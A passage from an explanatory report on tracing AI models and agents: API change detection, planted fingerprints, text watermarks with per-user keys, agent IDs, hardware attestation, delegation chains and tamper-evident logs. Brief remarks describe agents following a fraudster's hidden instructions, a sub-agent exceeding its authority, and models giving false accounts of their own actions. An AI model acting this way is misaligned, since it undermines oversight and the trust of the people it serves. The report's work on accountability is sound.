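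Tied prompts are easy to find by trying random tokens three times each. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. B3IT then sends five such prompts three times each, or 15 one-token queries per check. On altered models like those in the earlier study, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at a similar cost.

An examiner who relied on one prompt and so few queries would get many false alarms. An unchanged service with two tied tokens has a 2 × (½)³, or 25%, chance of giving the same token three times in a row. Ten repetitions would reduce this to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged over the five prompts and, when monitoring live services once a day, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

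Lasting changes were detected on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The other seven have no direct confirmation, so the false alarm rate in live use is again unknown.

Both methods can show that something changed between two dates, but not what. New weights, a revised system prompt and different graphics processors can all trigger an alarm. An alarm would still help Ashdown if the service had changed the night before the roofer's bank details did.

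Outsiders have to save a version's outputs while it is still in use, because they can't query it after Calder replaces it. If Ashdown had saved a few hundred answers to fixed prompts each week, an examiner could later run the same prompts on Calder's archived versions and see which ones give matching answers. The archived copies would have to run with the original settings and on similar hardware, or the examiner might reject the right one.

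## What do marks planted in advance add?

A mark planted in advance can distinguish copies of a model that are otherwise identical. Northfield could send one customer a copy of Heron trained to answer a secret question with "amber", and another customer a copy trained to answer "walnut". The copies would have nearly the same weights and give nearly the same answers to everything else, but Northfield could tell them apart by asking the secret question.

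A wristband works because its number has nothing to do with the baby's appearance. Northfield likewise chooses each mark at random, so closely related copies are no more likely to share a mark than unrelated ones. If each mark is a string of L random bits, two copies share a mark with probability 2⁻ᴸ. With 1,000 customers and 40-bit marks, there are 499,500 pairs of copies, and the chance that at least one pair shares a mark is about 1 in 2.2 million. Northfield can make that chance as small as it likes by using longer marks.

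A mark can identify who leaked a model only if every copy has its own. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing models that several parties train together, distinguishes proving ownership from identifying a recipient and notes that the latter requires an identifier for each copy. For example, in January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an internal model. According to Xu and colleagues, an employee of a corporate partner with early access had released it. A mark shared by all the early-access copies could have shown that the model was Mistral's, but tracing the leak to a partner would have required a separate mark for each one.

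### Training a model on secret answers

To plant a fingerprint of this kind, a developer writes pairs of secret questions and unusual answers and fine-tunes the model on them. Training reduces the loss

−Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to question xᵢ. A secret answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1. To check a suspect service, the developer asks the questions and counts the expected answers, which requires no access to the weights.

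Good question-and-answer pairs are hard to choose. A model can memorise a meaningless string of characters without much effect on its other behaviour, but the string looks nothing like a customer's question. Ordinary questions with random answers harm that behaviour more, because training has to push the model far from what it would normally write. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that are sensible but uncommon. For example, the marked model answers "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for the official language of Germany. The method excludes the most likely next tokens, which together have 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the k next most likely tokens.

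That random choice also limits the false match rate. The choice is independent of every unmarked model, so such a model gives the secret answer with a probability of at most 1/k. If the developer asks M questions and claims a match when more than m answers agree, then

false match rate ≤ exp[−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²].

If k = 3 and a match requires agreement on more than 150 of 300 questions, the false match rate is at most about 1 in 17 million. This limit applies even to an unmarked copy of the same model, which is the hardest case for tests of inherited features.

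Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without a significant drop in its scores on standard tests. When the fingerprints instead paired ordinary questions with random answers, scores fell markedly beyond 256 fingerprints. A developer may need many fingerprints because each question stops being secret once the developer has used it as evidence.

### Chain & Hash

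Someone could find a question that a finished model answers oddly and then claim to have planted the answer. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a cryptographic hash to make such claims harder to invent. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a chosen number to a text that produces it. Northfield would use it as follows:

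1. Write ten secret questions, Q, and a list, R, of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question qᵢ, calculate Hash(qᵢ, Q, R), using the question itself, all ten questions and the whole list of answers.
3. Divide the result by 256 and use the remainder to pick an answer from the list.
4. Fine-tune Heron to give the ten answers chosen in this way.

To prove its claim, Northfield reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then recalculate the ten answers and ask the suspect model the questions. Changing one word of one question changes all ten hashes, so a claimant cannot simply write a list to fit the answers a model already gives.

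Fine-tuning may erase some of the answers, so the researchers accept two correct answers out of ten. If an unmarked model gives each expected answer with probability p, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

They set p at 0.001, about twice the highest rate they measured on four models before planting anything. This gives a false match rate of about 1 in 22,000. A marked model that still gives each planted answer 90% of the time passes more than 99.99% of the time.

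The 1 in 22,000 figure applies to one list of questions chosen before anyone looked at the suspect model. A claimant who could try 22,000 lists would expect one to pass by luck, so a court should ask when the claimant settled on the list. Northfield could show that it did so in advance by depositing a hash of the list with a third party before releasing Heron.

A deployer's system prompt can also stop a model from giving its planted answer. When Russinovich and colleagues left varied system prompts out of the training, an instruction to talk like a pirate made the fingerprint fail. When they included them, models gave the expected answers to random-token questions with a probability above 99%, whatever the system prompt. For questions in ordinary English, the average probability was 83%.

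### A separate mark for every recipient

Planting each new set of answers normally takes a new training run. The runs for Chain & Hash took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight graphics processors, so the total time would be large if Northfield had hundreds of recipients. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a generator once for each base model, which takes 25 to 120 hours on a single processor. The developer then types a description, in effect "if you receive this string, reply with this user's ID". In one pass, the generator produces a small set of weight changes that gives the model that behaviour, and the developer adds them to the recipient's copy.

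The generator worked for 96% to 100% of 300 descriptions that were not in its training data, depending on the model. This result is less demanding than it appears, because the researchers counted a mark as working if the secret string made the model's replies significantly more similar to the target than another prompt did. A reply did not have to reproduce the user's ID exactly. They also report no test of one recipient's secret string on another recipient's copy. All the marks come from the same generator, so two of them could be unexpectedly similar, and Northfield would need to measure how often that happens before accusing a customer.

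Giving every recipient a completely different set of marks is vulnerable to recipients pooling their copies. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random selection of recipients, so that any two copies share some fingerprints. To trace a copy, the developer tries every fingerprint on it and, for each one that works, adds a point to every recipient who was given it. With 2,048 fingerprints and a 24.3% chance of receiving each one, a typical copy contains about 498, so its recipient scores about 498 if all of them still work. An innocent recipient averages about 121, with a standard deviation of about 10, so mistaking one for the source is practically impossible. Even if later fine-tuning erased 40% of the fingerprints, the scores would be about 299 and 73. In tests with 2,048 recipients, three of whom had combined their copies, the method nearly always identified at least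 one of the three.

### What survives ordinary changes

Planted fingerprints usually survive fine-tuning and 8-bit quantization. How well they survive merging depends on the marked model's share of the result.

| Change | Fingerprint | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nasery and colleagues, 1,024 pairs | 77% of pairs |
| Fine-tuning | Nasery and colleagues, 8,192 pairs | More than 60% of pairs |
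| Fine-tuning | Prompt2Fingerprint | Working mark in 146 of 150 copies |
| 8-bit quantization | Prompt2Fingerprint | 94% to 100% of marks, depending on the model |
| 8-bit quantization | Chain & Hash | Probability of the expected answer down by less than 2.5% |
| Merging, marked model's share 80% | Nasery and colleagues, 1,024 pairs | 92% of pairs |
| Merging, marked model's share 50% | Nasery and colleagues, 1,024 pairs | 61% of pairs |
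| Merging, marked model's share 20% | Nasery and colleagues, 1,024 pairs | 11% of pairs |

The merging results are for simple averaging with Meta's chat version of the same Llama model. Eleven per cent of 1,024 pairs is still more than 100 unusual answers, which could be good evidence. But the formula for the false match rate could not support a claim based on so few matches, because it allows for an unmarked model matching a third of the pairs by luck. The examiner would have to measure how often unmarked models actually match.

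Chain & Hash fingerprints also survived fine-tuning, though examiners sometimes had to try repeatedly. In 47 of 48 combinations of model, question type and system prompt, 35 attempts or fewer gave a 99% chance of seeing two correct answers. The other combination needed 270. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If an examiner puts the same ten questions to an unmarked model 35 times, and each answer has an independent 0.001 chance of matching, the chance of seeing at least two of the expected answers rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 4%.

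These figures come from changes that were not intended to remove a mark. Adversarial tests have defeated marks and fingerprints once thought robust, so a missing mark cannot prove that a model is unrelated.

### Why a mark identifies the branch and not the twig

Surviving fine-tuning is useful for proving descent, but it also means that derivatives inherit their parent's marks. If Northfield marks Heron before releasing it, Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal will both give the secret answers. Calder has to plant a further mark after its own fine-tuning if it wants to tell its model from its sibling:

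| Mark | Heron | Heron-Legal | Heron-Ledger | Quantized Heron-Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's, planted in Heron before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calder's, planted in Heron-Ledger after fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calder's, planted only in the quantized copy | No | No | No | Yes |

Unlike weight similarity, marks planted at different stages can also show which model came first. Russinovich and colleagues consider a dispute in which one company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the second company's version. The first two companies can both find their marks in the third company's model. The first company settles the dispute by showing that its mark is also in the second company's version. In the invented case, Northfield's mark would be in Heron-Ledger, but Calder's would not be in Heron.

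Inherited marks can cause mistakes when a developer retrains a model repeatedly. Suppose Calder adds a new mark to Heron-Ledger every month. June's version carries the marks from April, May and June, and the latest mark identifies it. If quantization erased June's mark, the examiner would find only April's and May's and conclude that the model was May's version. Adding several marks each month would make this error less likely.

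### Marking the text with a green list

An examiner can look for an output watermark in an email without querying any model. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a design on which many later schemes build. Before each token, the server does the following:

1. It uses a secret key and the previous token to start a random number generator.
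2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. The server adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's probability relative to red ones by e^δ.
4. The server picks the next token using the adjusted probabilities.

With δ = 2, the multiplier is 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the red word had a probability of 99.9%, it falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore has little effect, and provides little evidence, in passages where only one word will do. Android Authority, summarising an explanation by Anthropic, gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the only accurate next word is "Mathematica". Computer code has the same problem.

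To test a text of T tokens, someone with the key works out which tokens were green and counts them. If the count is G, the score is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √[Tγ(1 − γ)].

Suppose half the vocabulary is green for each token, and 130 of the 200 tokens in an email are green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. The email has 30 more, so its score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.2. Unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring that high.

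A threshold of 4 gives a false match rate of about 3 in 100,000, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend no single threshold. In their test on 200-token passages from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the threshold of 4 caught 98.4% of them. Repetition can cause false matches because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. A letter that repeats "invoice number" twenty times could score high by accident. Counting each pair only once avoids this.

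The server applies this watermark while choosing words, without changing the model's weights. A company that downloads Heron's weights can run them on a server that doesn't apply the watermark, so Northfield cannot rely on it to track copies of Heron.

### A million keys

Calder could give each user a separate key and try to trace an email to the user whose key fits. Suppose it has a million users, and the 200-token email has 130 green tokens under Ashdown's key. A 1 in 90,000 chance of coincidence would be strong evidence if Calder had reason to test only Ashdown. If it tested all the keys, however, about 11 innocent users would score as high:

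1,000,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 11.

With no other evidence, Ashdown would be one of about twelve suspects. (An exact calculation instead of the usual bell-curve approximation gives odds of about 1 in 75,000, or 13 innocent users.)

Calder can control this error by raising the threshold. To keep the chance of matching any innocent user to 1%, it needs a false match rate of 1 in 100 million per key. That requires a z-score of about 5.6, or 140 green tokens out of 200. Typical marked text in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues would pass, with nearly 160 green tokens.

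A short email is harder. In 60 tokens, the same standard requires 52 green tokens, but typical marked text would have about 48. That gives a z-score of 4.6, which would be enough to identify Calder's service if all its users shared one key, but not to pick out one user among a million.

### Spelling out a user's ID

Testing every user's key is also slow. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, point out that ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Their scheme encodes each user's ID in binary, with two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1. If Ashdown's ID is 0110, the service marks its text with the 0 key for the first digit, the 1 keys for the second and third, and the 0 key for the fourth. A million users need only 20 digits, so an examiner tests 40 keys instead of a million.

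With a threshold of 4 for each key, an unmarked text has about a 0.1% chance of triggering at least one of the 40 keys by accident. It would falsely match a user only if it triggered a key for all 20 digits, which is practically impossible. The more realistic danger is that editing damages part of a genuine ID. If two digits are unreadable, four users match the remaining digits. If the examiner misreads a digit, the resulting ID may belong to someone else.

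Cohen and colleagues replace the plain ID with a fingerprinting code to protect innocent users, even when several users combine their texts. They compare this to a film distributor who hides a different codeword in each reviewer's copy, one letter in each of several scenes. If some reviewers leak a version that combines scenes from their copies, the distributor can still identify at least one of them. The chance of accusing an innocent reviewer is extremely small as long as no more than a fixed number, c, worked together.

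The cost is that tracing needs more text. In the scheme by Cohen and colleagues, the amount grows in proportion to

c² × log²(c) × log(n),

where n is the number of users. Going from a thousand users to a million only doubles it, but allowing for four colluders instead of two multiplies it by 16. Shorter passages still show that the text came from the service. The full guarantee also requires a watermark that nobody can detect without the key, which is a stricter condition than the green-list scheme meets. For weaker watermarks, the researchers prove a weaker guarantee.

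Per-user marks would let a provider trace everything its customers write, including harmless text. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a design that deliberately limits how much evidence any single text can provide, while still letting an examiner estimate what share of a large collection is marked. A regulator could use this design to measure how much AI text is in circulation, but an investigator could not use it to trace the roofer's email.

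### Who holds the key

The provider normally keeps the key, so outsiders depend on the provider to run the test. Anthropic is a current example. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the company is marking text from its new Claude models to comply with European Union transparency rules. The marks cover all text from supported models in every product, according to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*. In August 2026 the company said it would soon offer a public detection service, but on 20 November *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that most people still could not test for the mark.

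In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a model's watermark without the key. The model was asked to copy out a sentence and then choose one of four words, to see whether its preference changed with the text just before the choice. A published test of this kind found nothing in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that model is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable and none in two sibling models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time.

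The result was still inconclusive by the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions of the text more often than others. An unwatermarked model from another developer also showed a shift of the same size. After Anthropic added both siblings to its list of marked models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. But someone with the key could probably have settled the question with one long passage.

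The key to a green-list watermark is kept secret because the false match rate is predictable only while nobody else can write text to fit it. Anyone who has the key can produce text that passes the test, so if Calder held the only key and accused Ashdown, a court would need some assurance that Calder had not written the email itself. An independent examiner could hold the key and run the test, but Calder would still need a copy to mark its text.

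A match also cannot distinguish between customers or models that share a key. If Northfield ran Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal on its own servers with the same key, their watermarks would be identical, even if the two models wrote very differently. With separate keys, a few hundred words of text would be enough to tell them apart. Anthropic has not disclosed how it assigns keys, so outsiders do not know whether its detector could distinguish Fable from its siblings.

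The mark can also appear in text that the watermarked service did not write. Nasery and colleagues cite research in which a student model acquired its teacher's watermark through distillation. This could help Northfield show that a rival had distilled Heron, which comparing weights cannot do, but it also means that an email with Heron's watermark might have come from the rival's model. Axios warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude has only tidied it up, though Anthropic says that when Claude proofreads, it marks only its corrections.

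Calder could also give each of Ashdown's forty agents its own watermark key. A long enough email might then be traced to agent 17. The watermark would help much less with the payment, because a change of bank details is mostly an account number, which leaves the agent no choice of words for a watermark to influence.

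## Can two running copies of the same model be told apart?

Nobody can tell two running copies apart by their outputs if the copies have the same weights, settings and context. In practice, agents soon differ because they get different tasks, read different documents and act at different times. Those differences help an investigator only if somebody recorded them, so the chance of identifying agent 17 depends mostly on what Ashdown and Calder set up before the payment.

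### Why outputs alone are not enough

A model's answer depends on its weights (w), its settings (s) and its context (c), which is the text it has in view. Together these fix the probability of every possible answer y, written P(y | w, s, c). The argument has four steps:

1. Agents 3 and 17 have the same weights, the same settings and the same text in view.
2. Each therefore gives any answer with the same probability: P₃(y) = P₁₇(y) for every y.
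3. The total variation distance between them is therefore 0.
4. A test's true match rate can exceed its false match rate by no more than that distance. A test that attributes 90% of agent 17's answers to agent 17 will do the same with 90% of agent 3's.

If a test has to pick one of two equally likely copies, it will be right half the time. With forty copies, it will be right one time in forty. Collecting more answers separates near-identical models, but it doesn't help with copies of the same model. Each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is still 1 however many answers are collected.

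Agents 3 and 17 will often write different emails because the service picks words at random. The differences don't show which agent wrote which email, since both agents were equally likely to write either one. But if the service saves the random seed behind each answer, an examiner could check which of the forty seeds reproduces a given email.

The tiny numerical differences between graphics processors would at best identify a machine, not an instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that one piece of hardware can process requests from several instances in a single batch.

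### What differs once the copies start work

| What differs | Evidence it can leave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text of the task | Several agents may have the same task |
| Context | Details in an email that only one agent had read | The investigator needs saved transcripts to compare |
| Memory | Notes that the agent stored | Agents may share one set of notes |
| Tools and permissions | An action that only some agents were able to take | This shortens the list of suspects but may not name one |
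| Hardware | A machine name or IP address | One server may run all forty agents |
| Time | The times of each start, action and stop | Several agents may act within the same second |

An agent's context can be very strong evidence of whether it wrote a message. Suppose the email to the roofer mentions a broken skylight, and only agent 17 had opened the invoice that describes it. If agent 17 was 1,000 times more likely than any other agent to write that detail, and all forty were equally suspect beforehand, the probability that agent 17 wrote the email is 1,000 ÷ 1,039, or 96%. If all forty agents could read the invoice in a shared folder, the probability stays at 2.5%.

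### Recognising agents from their actions

Several experiments in 2026 identified agents by what they did instead of what they wrote. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. All the models used the same harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. A classifier then predicted which model produced each session. Its F1 score was 96% for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks and 45% for the hardest on another, while guessing would score about 7%.

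The classifier was trained on sessions from one harness, and its accuracy fell almost to chance on sessions from a second. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the average F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier also had trouble recognising when a session came from a model it had not been trained on. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to name when it was included in the training, but when the researchers left it out, the AUC for recognising its sessions as unknown was between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets of tasks, which is worse than guessing.

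Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *Whose Agent Are You?*) built a website to identify agent products. It recorded how each visitor opened an encrypted connection, formatted and timed its requests, and moved the mouse. A classifier using all of this information separated six agent products from each other, from people and from ordinary web crawlers without error. After only three requests, its F1 score was above 60%. Three of the six products ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the classifier must have distinguished those three by the software around the model.

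Coding agents have recognisable habits too. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a classifier that identified agents was only 0.007 less accurate on tasks it had not seen in training, which suggests that it had learned the agents' style of working. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) tries to identify the model behind a coding agent from how the agent checks its own changes, recovers from a temporary test failure and handles an outdated test that contradicts the user's instructions.

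None of these experiments tested whether two copies of one model in the same harness can be told apart. The classifiers did well on subjects that were different, as did the face recognition algorithms that NIST tested on mugshots. A bank could use such a classifier to rule out a human thief or another company's agent, but all forty of Ashdown's agents would remain suspects. An agent that has kept its own notes for months might develop distinct habits. Testing this would take an experiment on many long-running copies of one agent.

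### Giving each agent an ID

The alternative is to give every agent a unique identifier when it starts and record that identifier with each action. Chan and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Chan and others developed the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. An agent ID needs cryptography to stop others from faking it. It can also include a description of the system, certificates about its properties and a link to the person or company responsible for it. To make that link, someone has to verify the identity of the person or company and attach it to the agent or its actions. Licence plates and registries link cars to drivers in a similar way.

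Existing identifiers do only part of this job. An IP address can change, and many users may share it. OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password, issues tokens that each work with one service. If agent 17 logs in to a bank and an email provider, its two tokens don't show that the same agent visited both, and they don't connect it to any helper it starts. An agent ID could link agent 17 to both visits and to its helpers.

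*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of identity that people often confuse. Model identity refers to the weights, agent identity to the configuration (such as the system prompt and tools), workload identity to the running process, and delegated identity to the authority that a person or company has granted. Ashdown's forty agents share one model identity and, if Ashdown configured them alike, one agent identity. Only their workload identities must differ.

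### What a valid key proves

The usual safeguard against a faked name is a pair of keys. Agent 17 keeps a private key secret, and anyone can look up the matching public key. The bank sends a new random number n, and the agent returns a signature,

σ = Sign(private key, n).

The bank then runs Verify(public key, n, σ). Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key, and the new random number prevents a thief from reusing an old signature.

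A valid signature proves that whoever responded to the bank could use the private key, but not that it was agent 17. Agent 3 might have read the key from a shared folder, or an engineer at Ashdown might have used it by hand. The signature also does not show that agent 17 was doing what Ashdown wanted, because an agent following a fraudster's hidden instructions can still produce a valid signature.

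Many agents have weaker credentials than this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because they work for anyone who has them. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard reduces the danger by tying a token to a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

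Short-lived credentials also help, because a thief who steals a key that expires after ten minutes has at most ten minutes to use it. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, issues such credentials after checking certain properties of the requesting program. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container, not the weights running inside it, so Calder could replace Heron-Ledger with Heron-Legal and still have a valid credential.

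### Delegation records

Agent 17 might start a sub-agent, 17a, to look up the roofing firm. A delegation record is a signed statement of who passed authority to whom, for which actions and until when. A chain of these records could run from Ashdown's finance manager to agent 17 and on to 17a. Each step should narrow the permissions and never widen them:

permissions of manager ⊇ permissions of agent 17 ⊇ permissions of agent 17a.

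Suppose the manager is allowed to approve payments up to £500,000, agent 17 can approve payments up to £200,000, and 17a can only read supplier records. If 17a changes a firm's bank details, the chain shows that 17a exceeded its authority. But the chain does not show what agent 17 asked 17a to do, so an investigator also needs the messages between them.

OAuth was designed mainly for a single step of delegation. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent for a financial plan. That agent starts a second agent to handle tax, which opens client data without authorisation. They argue that OAuth would not leave a clear record of how authority passed along the chain, so it would be unclear who was responsible. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps,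 and called this the central gap in accountability. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry authorisation details through a series of calls.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can show which weights a server loaded. A secure chip in the server holds a private key that ordinary software cannot read. As the server starts up, its software adds a hash of each file it loads to a running value in the chip:

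m_new = Hash(m_old, Hash(file)).

If the weights are among those files, changing a single weight changes the final value. An examiner sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it together with the final value, and the examiner compares that value with the one for a reference copy.

This would easily make some distinctions that are difficult for similarity tests, such as telling Heron-Ledger from Heron-Legal, or Tuesday's quantized copy from last week's full-precision one, with practically no chance of a false match. It would not separate the forty agents. It also wouldn't prove that those weights wrote a particular email, since a server can load one model and forward requests to another. To prove that, the software that the chip has checked would have to sign every output along with the agent's ID and the time.

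Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce a limit of one running copy per agent without a link to hardware. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, would tie each agent's identity to a secure chip or a smart card, so a thief could not use a copied ID on another machine. But if two agents run on the same server, the chip identifies only the server. Each agent would still need its own key, and the server's software would have to stop the agents from using each other's keys.

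Ramil and colleagues leave secure hardware out of their scheme so that more systems can use the scheme. They propose comparing an agent's behaviour with a stored profile to detect an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. That check would have the same weaknesses as other tests of outputs, and it could not detect when one copy of a model is replaced by an identical copy.

### Three agents, one key

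Suppose Ashdown uses agents 5, 17 and 31 to clear out old records from a database that another company hosts. The agents run on one server and share one API key. At 02:14:07, a command deletes the records of all current tenants. The hosting company's log shows the time, the key, the server's IP address, the command and a request number. Only the request number could differ depending on which agent sent the command, and the log doesn't link that number to an agent, so there is no reason to suspect one agent more than the others.

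To find out which agent it was, the investigator needs a second log from Ashdown's side, with these fields:

| Field | Example | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance ID, added by the harness | agent-17, run 4 | The link between an action and one agent |
| The hosting company's request number | 88213 | An exact match between the two logs |
| Time, from synchronised clocks | 02:14:07.318 | The order of events, and the fallback if the request number is missing |
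| Full command and reply | Delete all current tenants; completed | The difference between the deletion and a harmless search |
| Parent and task | Started by agent-2 for task 611 | Who gave the agent the job |
| Hash of the weights, system prompt and settings | a91f… | Whether a recent update was involved |
| Text the agent had just read | A note headed "Old tenants" | Whether the cause was a bad instruction, an attack or a malfunction |
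| Human approval | None | Whether a person agreed to the deletion |

The first two fields are enough to identify the agent if both logs are accurate. The next two help if the request number is missing, and the last four help explain why the deletion happened.

Suppose there are no request numbers and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds. Agent 5 sent a command at 02:14:06, agent 17 sent one at 02:14:08, and agent 31 had been idle for an hour. The investigator can rule out agent 31 but cannot choose between the other two. If Ashdown's log also has the full commands, and agent 5's was only a search, the investigator can rule out agent 5 as well, leaving agent 17.

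Complete logs can also clear all three agents. If the logs record every command the agents sent and none of those commands deleted anything, someone else probably had a copy of the key. If the logs are incomplete, nobody can rule that out.

The investigation would have been easier if each agent had its own key, because the hosting company's log alone would have shown that agent 17's key was used. But Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

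The log is also better evidence if it does not come from the agent itself. A model can give a false account of what it did, so the harness or the database should write the entries. To make later tampering detectable, the logging software can include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If Ashdown regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider, it cannot alter an earlier entry without changing every hash after it. This proves that the entries have not changed since the deposit, but not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them.

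A record of human approval can also mean less than it appears to. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive constant requests from agents start clicking "allow" without reading them.

### When an instance changes

An ID has to last long enough to be useful, but an agent can change a great deal while it runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long-lived agent keep its ID through a restart as long as its core attributes and memory survive. A short-lived agent would get a new ID each time it runs, and a copy would get a new ID along with a record of the agent it came from.

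These rules are conventions, and another scheme could choose different ones. Too many IDs are safer for an investigator than too few. A court that decides to treat an agent and its copies as one actor can group their linked IDs, but if several agents have shared one ID, nobody can separate their actions afterwards. Ashdown could therefore record a lasting name for each agent and a new number for each run, such as "agent-17, run 4".

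Copied memory can mislead an investigator. Suppose agent 17 promises the roofer on Wednesday that payment is on its way, and on Friday Ashdown copies agent 17's memory into a new agent, 41. Both agents now have notes of the promise, although agent 41 did not exist when agent 17 made it. Only a record of when Ashdown made the copy can show which agent made the promise. If the copied files include agent 17's private key, each agent can also sign as the other, so agent 41 needs a new key before it starts work.

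An update can change an agent's behaviour while its ID stays the same. Calder might replace the model but leave agent 17 with the same name, memory and key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to the signatures of its current code and model, and checking those signatures before every critical operation. After an update, agent 17 would need a new credential, which would leave a dated record of the change. But if the signatures do not cover the system prompt, Calder could rewrite the prompt without changing the credential.

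Sub-agents are easier to handle in principle. Huang and colleagues propose giving each one its own ID with a verifiable link to its parent. But they describe a shop that runs thousands of assistants for a few minutes each, and warn that issuing and cancelling so many credentials could overwhelm existing systems.

The scheme does not cover agents that merge. If agents 17 and 23 combine their notes into one new agent and then stop, the natural solution is to give the new agent its own ID and record 17 and 23 as its parents. Each note should also keep its author and date. Otherwise, if the combined notes contain the wrong bank details, nobody will know which agent supplied them.

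### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and found that none covered an agent's identity from creation to retirement. These are some of their assessments:

| Standard | Main use | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Identifying running programs | Ready to use, but does not cover permissions |
| OAuth 2.0 | Giving a program limited access to an account | Partial; does not handle chains of agents |
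| Model Context Protocol | Connecting agents to tools | Partial; leaves out identity by design |
| Agent2Agent | Communication between agents | Partial; gaps in how long tokens last and what they permit |
| SAML | Letting people sign in through a browser | Unsuitable for agents |

Standards bodies are still discussing what an ID should identify. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a session at IETF 127, an internet standards meeting, on whether OAuth's client identifiers refer to software or to one instance of it. The standards community has not always been precise about this difference, which is the same as that between Heron-Ledger and agent 17. Another session covered how to trace agents' delegation and interactions. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan found less duplication between W3C's and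 the IETF's work on AI than one might expect, although many other groups are also writing standards.

In the United States, NIST asked for comments in February 2026 on basic questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and what an ID needs to contain (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST published design principles in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, has also advised NIST on agent security (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

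NIST's project concentrates on agents inside organisations. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to identify outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. Those are the agents that a bank or a roofer would most want to identify. They are harder to deal with because nobody is in charge of agents on the open internet, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. In contrast, a company can impose rules on its own agents, and a group of companies can agree on rules for a shared platform. The study lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safety measures depend on.

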